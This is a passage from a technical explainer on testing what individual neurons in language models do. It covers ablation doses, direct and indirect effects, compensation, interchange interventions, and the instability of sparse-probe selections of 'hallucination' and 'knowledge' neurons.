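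In zero ablation, v is 0. In mean ablation, v is the neuron's average activation on some reference text. The choice matters because it determines how much of the neuron's signal the test removes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such choices on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on the original input, a′ its activation on an input that differs in the feature, and m the midpoint between them. Then

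λ(v) = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a λ of −1 gives the neuron the value it would have on the contrasting input. For example, if a neuron averages 4 on German text and 1 on English text, replacing its activation on German text has the following effects.

| Replacement | v | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over German text | 4 | 1 |
| Average over an equal mix of both | 2.5 | 0 |
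| Average over English text | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67 |

All four are forms of ablation, but on average the first changes nothing and the last pushes the neuron beyond its English value. A reported rise in loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing v.

Zero ablation can also remove something unrelated to the feature. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-choice questions about capital cities and chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The effect carried over to new questions, but replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

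The reason is that these activations were nearly constant. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. The answer depended on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons contained information about a particular capital. A random-neuron control, such as those in the study of hallucination neurons, doesn't reveal this problem, because random neurons seldom supply a constant signal that affects the answer so much.

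*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids zero ablation because zero can lie outside a neuron's natural range, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does. For a neuron that is close to zero on most text, though, setting it to zero differs little from setting it to its average on text without the feature.

### Direct and indirect effects

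A neuron can affect a prediction by two routes. Its output vector goes into the residual stream and contributes directly to the final scores, and later layers also read that vector and change their own outputs in response. The final residual stream vector is

h_final = h_other + a·w + r(a)

where a is the neuron's activation, w is its output vector, r(a) is the sum of the later layers' outputs, and h_other is everything else. Ablation changes both a·w and r(a).

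*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* describes how to separate them. To measure the direct effect:

1. Run the model normally and save the activations of all later layers.
2. Run it with the neuron ablated, but overwrite the later layers with the saved values. Only a·w changes.

To measure the indirect effect:

1. Run the model with the neuron ablated and save the activations of all later layers.
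2. Run it with the neuron intact, but overwrite the later layers with the saved values. Only r(a) changes.

Suppose a neuron raises the correct token's logit by 1 directly and by another 2 through later layers. The first procedure lowers the logit by 1, the second lowers it by 2, and ordinary ablation lowers it by 3. The increases in loss may not add up in the same way, because loss is not a linear function of the logits.

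One can also calculate the direct route from the weights by multiplying w by the unembedding matrix U, as in the kurtosis test described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lowercase ones, which fits their apparent role. The lowercase tokens they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help the model write web addresses after a full stop, which the label "end of sentence" doesn't suggest.

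This reading needs no text, but it covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logits, and a later layer may cancel what the neuron writes. Only differences between tokens matter, because adding 2 to every token's logit leaves the probabilities the same.

### The German neuron from start to finish

Researchers applied all of these tests to L3.N669, a neuron in Pythia 70M. They first collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text from the European Parliament, fitted a logistic regression probe to each neuron separately, and scored each probe on 4,000 held-out examples. L3.N669 had the highest F1, 0.97. Every negative example was English, so the probe didn't test whether the neuron also fires on Dutch or Swedish.

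The researchers then ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text, which corresponds to a λ of about −1. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%, a large effect for one of 12,288 neurons.

Both routes contributed substantially to the rise. To examine the direct route, the researchers took the 200 most frequent tokens in each language and dropped those without letters and those common to both, which left 188 per language. The neuron's output vector strongly raised the scores of the German tokens and hardly changed the scores of the English ones.

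To test the indirect route, they looked for German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) whose last token the model predicted well with the neuron intact and badly without it. They kept those for which the indirect effect exceeded the direct one. To check that the trigram itself was responsible, they placed each one after 20 randomly chosen common German tokens. Ablating L3.N669 more than doubled the loss on the final set of trigrams.

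The researchers propose that neurons in later layers detect the start of a common German sequence and raise the score of its continuation, but only if L3.N669 is active. This could reduce interference, since the same neurons might otherwise respond to similar fragments in other languages. There isn't a separate later neuron for each trigram, so these neurons seem to work in combination. The researchers report the doubling only for trigrams selected for their dependence on L3.N669, and don't claim it holds for German trigrams in general. They are also unsure whether influencing these later neurons is L3.N669's only indirect role.

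Checkpoints saved during training show that a model can encode a feature in a neuron well before it makes much use of that neuron. L3.N669 had an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4%. The increase passed 10% at checkpoint 100. The model could also predict the German trigrams before it depended on the neuron to do so. Its loss on them didn't fall as the dependence grew, so it is unclear why training produced the dependence.

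### Accurate neurons that do little

L3.N669 was unusual. At some point in training, 229 neurons in the same model reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German, but ablating most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Many were accurate only briefly, around checkpoint 10. Picking one of these by its F1 at that checkpoint would have turned up a good detector of German whose removal barely changed the model's loss.

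But the model had so many German detectors at once that the others might have made up for the loss of any one. Ablating one neuron at a time can't rule this out, so the results for the 229 neurons are stronger evidence that an accurate detector isn't necessarily important than that these neurons did nothing.

A single neuron can have a smaller effect in a larger model, as the French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found show. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. The loss on other languages barely changed, so even the 0.2% rise is evidence that the larger model uses the neuron, though it relies on it much less. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons and probably has many other ways to represent that a text is French.

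Ablating a whole set of language neurons can still have a sizeable effect in a larger model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selected sets of neurons for particular languages in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B and replaced their activations with their averages on other languages. The models originally scored 47.0% and 45.2% on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test where guessing would score 25%. The paper reports that replacing the activations removed 22% and 27% of the margin above chance in the target language, or about 5 percentage points. No other language lost more than 2.4 points.

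Ablating single neurons for facts about people hardly affected the Pythia models' answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already computed the fact, so the neurons only respond to it, or that several neurons may supply the same fact, so removing one has little effect.

Ablating the neurons as a group could help distinguish these explanations. It should hurt performance if the neurons are redundant, but do little if they only respond to a fact that the model reads from elsewhere. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a clear case of redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B. After "an", six neurons in six layers raise the scores of words that begin with a vowel. Removing any one of them hardly changed the predictions on 100 prompts, but removing all six changed them drastically.

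### When other units compensate

Ablation can also understate a neuron's contribution because later parts of the model change their outputs in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often made up for part of the damage. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the tests to single attention heads. Compensation was common but incomplete and noisy, and some of it came from a few "erasure" neurons that cancel what earlier components wrote.

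Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the correct token's logit, and a later erasure neuron responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the first neuron removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 3. The direct effect is 4 and the indirect effect is −1. If the erasure neuron subtracted 4, ablation would not change the logit, and we would have to measure the direct and indirect effects separately to see that the first neuron contributed anything.

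Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation doesn't require any unit to switch on after the damage. The unit was already opposing the signal, and ablation merely removes what it opposed. They model a later unit's contribution E to the answer as a straight line:

E(λ) = c + γ·λ

where c and γ are constants for each unit and λ is the dose applied to the earlier neuron. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the signal it opposes gets weaker. They fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 in four language models, and it predicted the contributions at doses of ½ and −½ fairly well. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. All of this comes mainly from one task, judging statements true or false, and from units chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about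 truth. It is a plausible account of compensation, but how far it extends to features such as French is unknown.

### Swapping in a value from another input

An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction than ablation does. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that supposedly represents years. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and save the neuron's activation.
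2. Run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", which it would normally complete with "2024".
3. During this second run, replace the neuron's activation with the saved one.
4. Check whether the model now answers "2001".

If the neuron carries the year the model uses, the answer should follow the year in the source prompt. An answer of "2024" means the swap had no effect, and an answer such as "the" means it disrupted the model without transferring the year. The share of prompt pairs that give the expected answer is the interchange accuracy.

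Huang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 XL and the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for its neurons. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and places, that covered 80,000 of the descriptions, and built two tasks for each concept. For places, one task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". The model could do every task perfectly without intervention. For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts and swapped different shares of a layer's neurons, chosen in three ways:

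- at random
- by how confidently GPT-4's description matched the concept
- by how strongly the neuron fired on words for the concept compared with other words in the test prompts

Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones on most tasks, which is unsurprising because many of the descriptions had already failed to predict when their neurons would fire. Descriptions about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Selection by activation did much better than selection by description throughout, although it had some advantage because it used the test prompts themselves.

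In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and the first layer is so near the input that swapping much of it may be almost the same as swapping the word itself. In middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap neurons across several layers to see an effect. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

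Interchange may also put a layer into a state that no text would produce. Each swapped activation is one that the neuron takes on some input, but it may not fit with the layer's other activations, as when a French neuron gets its English value while the rest of the layer keeps its French values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured this problem for three popular interventions that work on directions or learned units. All three pushed activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model's behaviour looked right.

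Such a departure can be harmless if later layers don't use it. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that it can also activate a hidden pathway, so that the intervention produces the expected answer in a way the model normally never does. A successful swap is therefore strong evidence that a neuron can control the answer, and slightly weaker evidence that it does so on ordinary text.

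### Single neurons that do change the answer

Several studies from 2026 found large effects from single neurons, including the "say a capital" neuron described earlier. The table compares three of them with the negative result from GPT-2 XL.

| Study | Task | Selection of neurons | Effect of one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Predict a word that depends on a number, verb or place | Descriptions, or activation on the concept | Never gave the expected new answer |
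| Ahmad and colleagues | Judge a statement true or false | Output weights, then effect on the answer | Carried 53% of the preference for the right answer |
| Yavuz | Answer a question in two steps | Effect on the answer | Switched the preferred answer in 8 of 32 cases |
| Shilov and colleagues | Copy a name from earlier in the text | Attribution scores | Largely determined the prediction |

The neuron in the second row is L18.N11065 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, one true and one false, and swapped the neuron's activations between them. The model's preference for the right verdict, summed over both statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. This is a large effect for one neuron, but on average the model still favored the right verdict. Much of the apparent conflict between this study and that of Huang and colleagues comes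 from what they measure. Huang and colleagues counted a swap as a success only if the answer followed the source prompt, and this swap would usually fail that test.

Yavuz's questions have an intermediate answer, such as "Simba" in a riddle about the Lion King whose answer is "Scar". He copied activations from a question whose answer is "Simba" into the run on the full riddle. Changing a single neuron was enough to make the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in one case out of 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, four out of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and three out of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. This is easier to achieve than making the intermediate answer the most likely of all tokens. Part of the effect was also general disruption, since copying activations for the full group of 12 neurons from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer.

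Two of these models are smaller than GPT-2 XL, so size alone can't explain why single neurons had effects in one study and not in the other. A more likely reason is that Huang and colleagues chose neurons by what they respond to, while the later studies chose them, at least in part, by how they affect the output. A neuron can respond to numbers without being the one that passes the number on. The later models also have gated neurons and were trained much more, and no study in the table varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

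For the copying task, Shilov and colleagues tested subsets of a seven-neuron group with nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers switched off. They measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original ones. Removing L23.N6134 from the group raised this divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The intact model may depend on this neuron less, because its other MLP neurons are still active.

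Narrow models give some of the cleanest results. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that solves Sudoku, on boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Fixing the neuron or neurons for one cell at their average activation lowered the logit of its correct digit by 11.4 and barely affected the other cell. The other cell is a very good control because it is on the same board in the same run. However, a model that only solves Sudoku has far fewer features to represent than a language model, so a neuron for each placement of a digit in a cell is less surprising.

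### Changing a probe's answer or the model's

An intervention can change a probe's prediction from a layer's activations without changing the model's output. *Psychological Concept Neurons* compares these two effects using the 60 statements of a standard Big Five personality questionnaire. The task was to identify which of the five traits a statement describes. For each trait, Harada and Hamada ranked the MLP units of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by how well their values just before the nonlinearity separated statements about that trait from the rest. They then raised the values of the units for a target trait to their 99th percentile and lowered those for the correct trait to their 1st percentile.

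Changing the top 30% of units in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, switched the probe's prediction to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but almost never made the model itself name that trait. Changing the top 30% of units in the whole model, roughly 138,000 of them, made the model name the target trait up to about half the time. The model often named a third trait instead, such as extraversion when the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality.

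The probe takes the residual stream at the intervention layer as input, so moving thousands of units towards their values for one trait was likely to change its prediction. The model's answer also depends on how later layers process those values and on paths that the intervention doesn't change. The layer 16 result is the most informative comparison, because a nearly identical change to the units had a large effect on the probe and almost none on the model's output.

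The model's output was a single word from a list of five, and the researchers intervened only on the first generated token, so the study doesn't test whether the units affect the personality expressed in free text. The intervention pushed 30% of all units to extreme values, so some of the changed answers may reflect general disruption to the model. Pushing a random 30% of units equally hard would show how many.

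## Testing whether other neurons would have done as well

A neuron can matter to a model and still be replaceable. *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?* (2023) distinguishes a neuron's salience from its uniqueness. A neuron is salient if its output is not negligible and changing it would affect the loss. It is unique if no linear combination of other neurons reproduces its output. Two neurons with identical weights can both be salient, but neither is unique. Ablation tests salience, but testing uniqueness means looking for other neurons that detect the feature, or affect the answer, just as well.

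### Why a sparse probe can make an arbitrary choice

Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on all other text. A probe that uses both gives French text a score of w_A + w_B plus an offset, so its loss depends on the two weights only through their sum. Suppose the best sum is 2.

| w_A | w_B | L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | L2 penalty (sum of squared weights) |
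|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so the data don't determine whether the probe keeps A, B or both. The L2 penalty is lowest when the weights are equal.

Real neurons are never quite identical, and a tiny difference can determine which one L1 keeps. If A's activation on French text is 1.01 instead of 1, A alone reaches a score of 2 with a weight of 1.98, while B alone needs a weight of 2. L1 therefore keeps A and drops B. In another sample, B might have the higher activation, and L1 would keep B instead. With L2, the weights in the first sample would be 1.00 for A and 0.99 for B, so the probe would still show that both neurons are informative.

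Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved the general version for linear regression. If two inputs are identical, L1 has no unique solution, while any strictly convex penalty, such as L2, gives them equal weights. They proposed combining the two penalties, which still sets many weights to zero but tends to keep or drop correlated inputs together. They bounded the difference between two such weights by an amount proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. This factor is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 and 0.77 for a correlation of 0.7, so the bound guarantees similar weights only for close duplicates.

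Exact search doesn't solve the problem. A proof that A is the best single neuron says nothing about how far behind B is.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements by a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict them. (This is a different group from the one that trained weight-sparse transformers.) They found the neurons in five steps:

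1. They asked a model trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining to answer.
2. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is".
3. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the output of its MLP, and averaged this separately over answer tokens and other tokens.
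4. They trained an L1 probe to recognise the answer tokens of wrong answers. The negatives were the answer tokens of correct answers and the remaining tokens of both kinds.
5. They kept the neurons with positive weights.

The measure in step 3, called CETT, is

CETT_j = ‖a_j·w_j‖ / ‖Σ a_i·w_i‖

where a_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is its output vector, and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. A neuron with a high activation but a short output vector therefore gets a low value.

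They tested the probes on one sampled answer per question and compared them with probes on the same number of random neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the result for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | Neurons kept per million | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NonExist |
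|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 350 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 10 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

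The chosen neurons beat random ones in every test except Llama-3.1-8B on invented things. This is good evidence that they carry more information about wrong answers than typical neurons do. Other neurons could still be equally good, because a random sample of a few dozen would probably miss them.

Gao and colleagues also argue that the neurons originate in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions. They applied the probes from the instruction-trained models to the corresponding base models, and the AUROC was above chance for all six models on three datasets. The neurons' weights had also changed less than average during instruction training. The probes' success suggests that the information was there before instruction training. But the result may not be special to these neurons, because the comparison was with chance, and probes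 on random neurons had also scored above chance in the instruction-trained models.

### Five checks on the selection

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues re-examined the claim using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They proposed five checks for any study that names a small set of neurons.

| Check | Procedure | Result that raises a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Find each selected neuron's highest correlation with an unselected one | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 in size |
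| Bootstrap stability | Repeat the selection on at least five random resamples of the training data | The average overlap between the selected sets is below 0.7 |
| L1 against L2 | Refit with an L2 penalty and take equally many top-ranked neurons | Fewer than 50% of the L1 neurons are among them |
| Control neurons | Multiply the activations by 0, 1 or 2, and do the same to random neurons from the same layers | The effect is not statistically significant, or random neurons have a similar one |
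| Overlap across data | Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | The average overlap is close to zero |

Overlap here means the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, the same calculation as IoU. The threshold of 0.7 is high, since two sets of ten neurons that share eight have an overlap of only 0.67.

Detection held up well on two datasets. As described earlier, 9 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.811, and 8 neurons reached 0.974 on BioASQ. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, 4 neurons reached only 0.628. Cavus and colleagues are wrong to compare their improvements on the first two datasets with the original ones, which they say are smaller. They calculated their improvements by subtracting 0.5 from an AUROC, whereas the original figures are gains in accuracy over random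 neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the figures match the Gemma-3-4B row above.

The first three checks all raised concerns. For TriviaQA, the researchers ran these checks on a repeat of the experiment that selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
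| Average overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1 neurons also at the top under L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a strongly correlated partner outside the set. Some are more replaceable than others, because the highest correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.97 share about 94% of their variance and are nearly interchangeable, but at 0.7 they share only about half. The check can also miss a replaceable neuron. If a neuron's activation is the sum of three independent, equally variable ones, its correlation with each is only 0.58, although the three together replace it perfectly.

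The other two checks are harder to interpret on their own. A resample leaves out about a third of the original examples, so too little data can change the selection even if no two neurons are interchangeable. Low overlap between the L1 and L2 rankings doesn't show which ranking is better. For example, if 20 identical neurons share a total weight of 2 under L2, each gets 0.1, and a less informative neuron with a weight of 0.5 ranks above them all. But together with the high correlations, the changes in selection and the low overlap are what one would expect if L1 were picking one neuron from each of several groups.

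### Effects on the answers and on other datasets

Setting the nine TriviaQA neurons to zero reduced Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% on 500 questions, averaged over five random seeds. Cavus and colleagues count this as support for the original claim that the neurons affect the model's behaviour, because the drop was statistically significant. But setting random neurons from the same layers to zero reduced accuracy to 48.2%, so suppressing the chosen neurons lowered it by only about one point more. The significance test compared the suppressed model with the unmodified one, not with this control.

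The direction of the effect is also surprising, since suppressing neurons that cause wrong answers should raise accuracy. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues also kept neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers.

In the fifth check, the sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than two random sets would, but TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. L16.N4146 appeared for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and again for BioASQ in MedGemma, which makes it the best candidate for a neuron with a general role. Nobody in the study ablated it separately, and it may just be the one usually selected from a group of correlated neurons.

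The best evidence that other neurons would have done as well comes from applying a probe trained on one dataset to another. The NQ-Open probe ranked BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.809, although no neuron was selected for both datasets. But its balanced accuracy was only 54%, so someone using it on BioASQ would have to choose a new threshold.

The results therefore still support the claim that a few neurons can predict wrong answers, at least for questions with short factual answers. They give weak support to the claim that suppressing those neurons changes the model's answers, and they count against the idea that the model represents hallucination in these particular neurons. Cavus and colleagues didn't retest the claim about pre-training.

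Their own study is limited by its very small neuron sets and its use of only five resamples, the minimum. Two sets of four neurons that share three have an overlap of 0.6, so selections of that size can pass the stability check only if they hardly ever change. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. Both models also come from the same family.

They also changed the original procedure. They labelled whole responses instead of answer tokens and counted refusals as wrong, so their probe may partly detect refusals. They also used a fixed penalty that kept 9 neurons in Gemma, while Gao and colleagues had kept about 35. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about this way of selecting neurons than about the original list of neurons.

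In an earlier follow-up, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) also found unstable selections. They trained L1 probes for five models on six kinds of task, including legal questions, moral judgements and finding flaws in code. When they retrained each probe with five random seeds, the average overlap between the selected sets was 0.467. They read this as moderate agreement that confirms a real signal. That is reasonable for detection, but it also means that two runs typically disagreed on about a third of the neurons. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

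Vaddi and Vaddi's probes transferred much less well than those of Cavus and colleagues, but their tasks were also much less alike. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the same kind of task and 0.563 on others. Transfer was best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to shared logical reasoning. But these were the only two multiple-choice tasks with more than three options, so the probes may have picked up on the format.

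### Do a few neurons hold a fact?

A similar dispute began when Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, that a handful of neurons in BERT express a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". For each of 27,738 facts, they wrote several prompts with the answer left blank and used integrated gradients to score every neuron's contribution to the right answer. To remove neurons that responded to the wording, they kept only those that scored at least 20% of the maximum on most of the prompts.

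Dai and colleagues found 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the output vectors of a fact's neurons to change the fact, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they used random neurons.

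These are real effects for about four neurons out of 36,864. But the small number comes partly from the method, because the researchers adjusted the required share of prompts until the average was two to five neurons. The other neurons also matter, since a fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.80 to 0.57, and the model could still give the right answer without its "knowledge neurons".

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected that the same method also finds neurons for things other than factual knowledge. They applied it to sentences in which BERT had to match a noun with either a singular determiner ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). The method found one neuron for the singular, L10.N2096, and one for the plural, L9.N1094. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these"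 or "those", and never for "this" or "that".

Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule of grammar or a fact. Suppression also rarely changed the model's choice, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two other models in which editing the neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

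Finding neurons for grammar doesn't refute the claim about facts, since a model could have neurons for both. The small effect on the model's choices is a stronger objection. If the remaining neurons still give the right answer in at least 94.8% of cases, the two neurons the method found can't be the only place where BERT represents grammatical number, though they may still be the two that contribute most.

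### How often alternatives exist

Researchers can test every subset of a small enough group of neurons. Yavuz did this for the riddles described earlier, in which copying the activations of 12 neurons can switch a model's preference from "Scar" to "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets. For the Lion King riddle, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B.

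Two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference in 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, counting only riddles where the full group did so. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it did so by more. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so the remaining cases may have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

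The attribution method can also change the list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored neurons in five models on six tasks, once with RelP and once with a method based on integrated gradients. The two methods' sets for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.16. Within one task, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set. Yet ablating these recurring neurons damaged their own task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. A list of neurons can therefore be specific to a task even if it isn't the only possible list.

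*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) explains why accuracy can't distinguish between such lists. Suppose one circuit puts the right answer 3 logits ahead, and another circuit that shares few of its connections gives every token the same score to within 1 logit. The right answer still leads by at least 1 logit in the second circuit, so both circuits give the right answer. The paper's theorem makes this precise under a linear approximation of the model. But the theorem assumes that two such circuits exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

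### Listing the substitutes

A simple way to find substitutes is to remove the chosen neurons from the list of candidates and search again:

1. Select the best k neurons and score a probe on held-out text.
2. Remove those neurons from the candidates, select the best k of the rest, and score a new probe.
3. Repeat until the score falls clearly below the first one.

Suppose the successive F1 scores for French with k = 1 are 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.78. Four neurons detect French about equally well, so naming only the first would be misleading. If the second score were 0.78, no other single neuron in that layer would be a close substitute for the first, though a combination of neurons might do as well. For k = 1, a researcher who has fitted a probe to every neuron can simply list all those that score close to the best.

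This procedure leaves the model unchanged, so it finds neurons that could replace the first set in detecting the feature. To find substitutes that the model uses, a researcher has to ablate the first set, repeat the attribution search on the damaged model, and ablate both sets together to check for redundancy, as in the test of the six neurons that favour vowels after "an".

When neurons are correlated, reporting the group is more accurate than reporting a single neuron. For example, if a researcher repeats the selection on 100 resamples, neuron A might appear 52 times, neuron B 47 times, and at least one of them 99 times. The selection then almost always includes one of the pair, but which one depends on the resample. A report could name both neurons, give their correlation, and state how well each does alone. An L2 penalty or a combined L1 and L2 penalty helps find such groups because it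 spreads weight across correlated neurons.

Correlation depends on the text, so neurons that look interchangeable on one dataset may differ on another. If one neuron fires on French and another on both French and Catalan, they may be perfectly correlated in a dataset without Catalan. L1 regularization could then keep the second neuron and discard the one that is specific to French. Researchers should measure correlations on varied text and check every substitute for false firings in the same way as the original neuron.

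Repeating the selection on other data can also help explain why the list of neurons is unstable. For French, one could select neurons on parliamentary speeches and again on novels, then test each probe on the other dataset. If the lists differ but the probes transfer well, several neurons probably carry the same general information. If the probes also transfer poorly, the first list may have been specific to parliamentary French.
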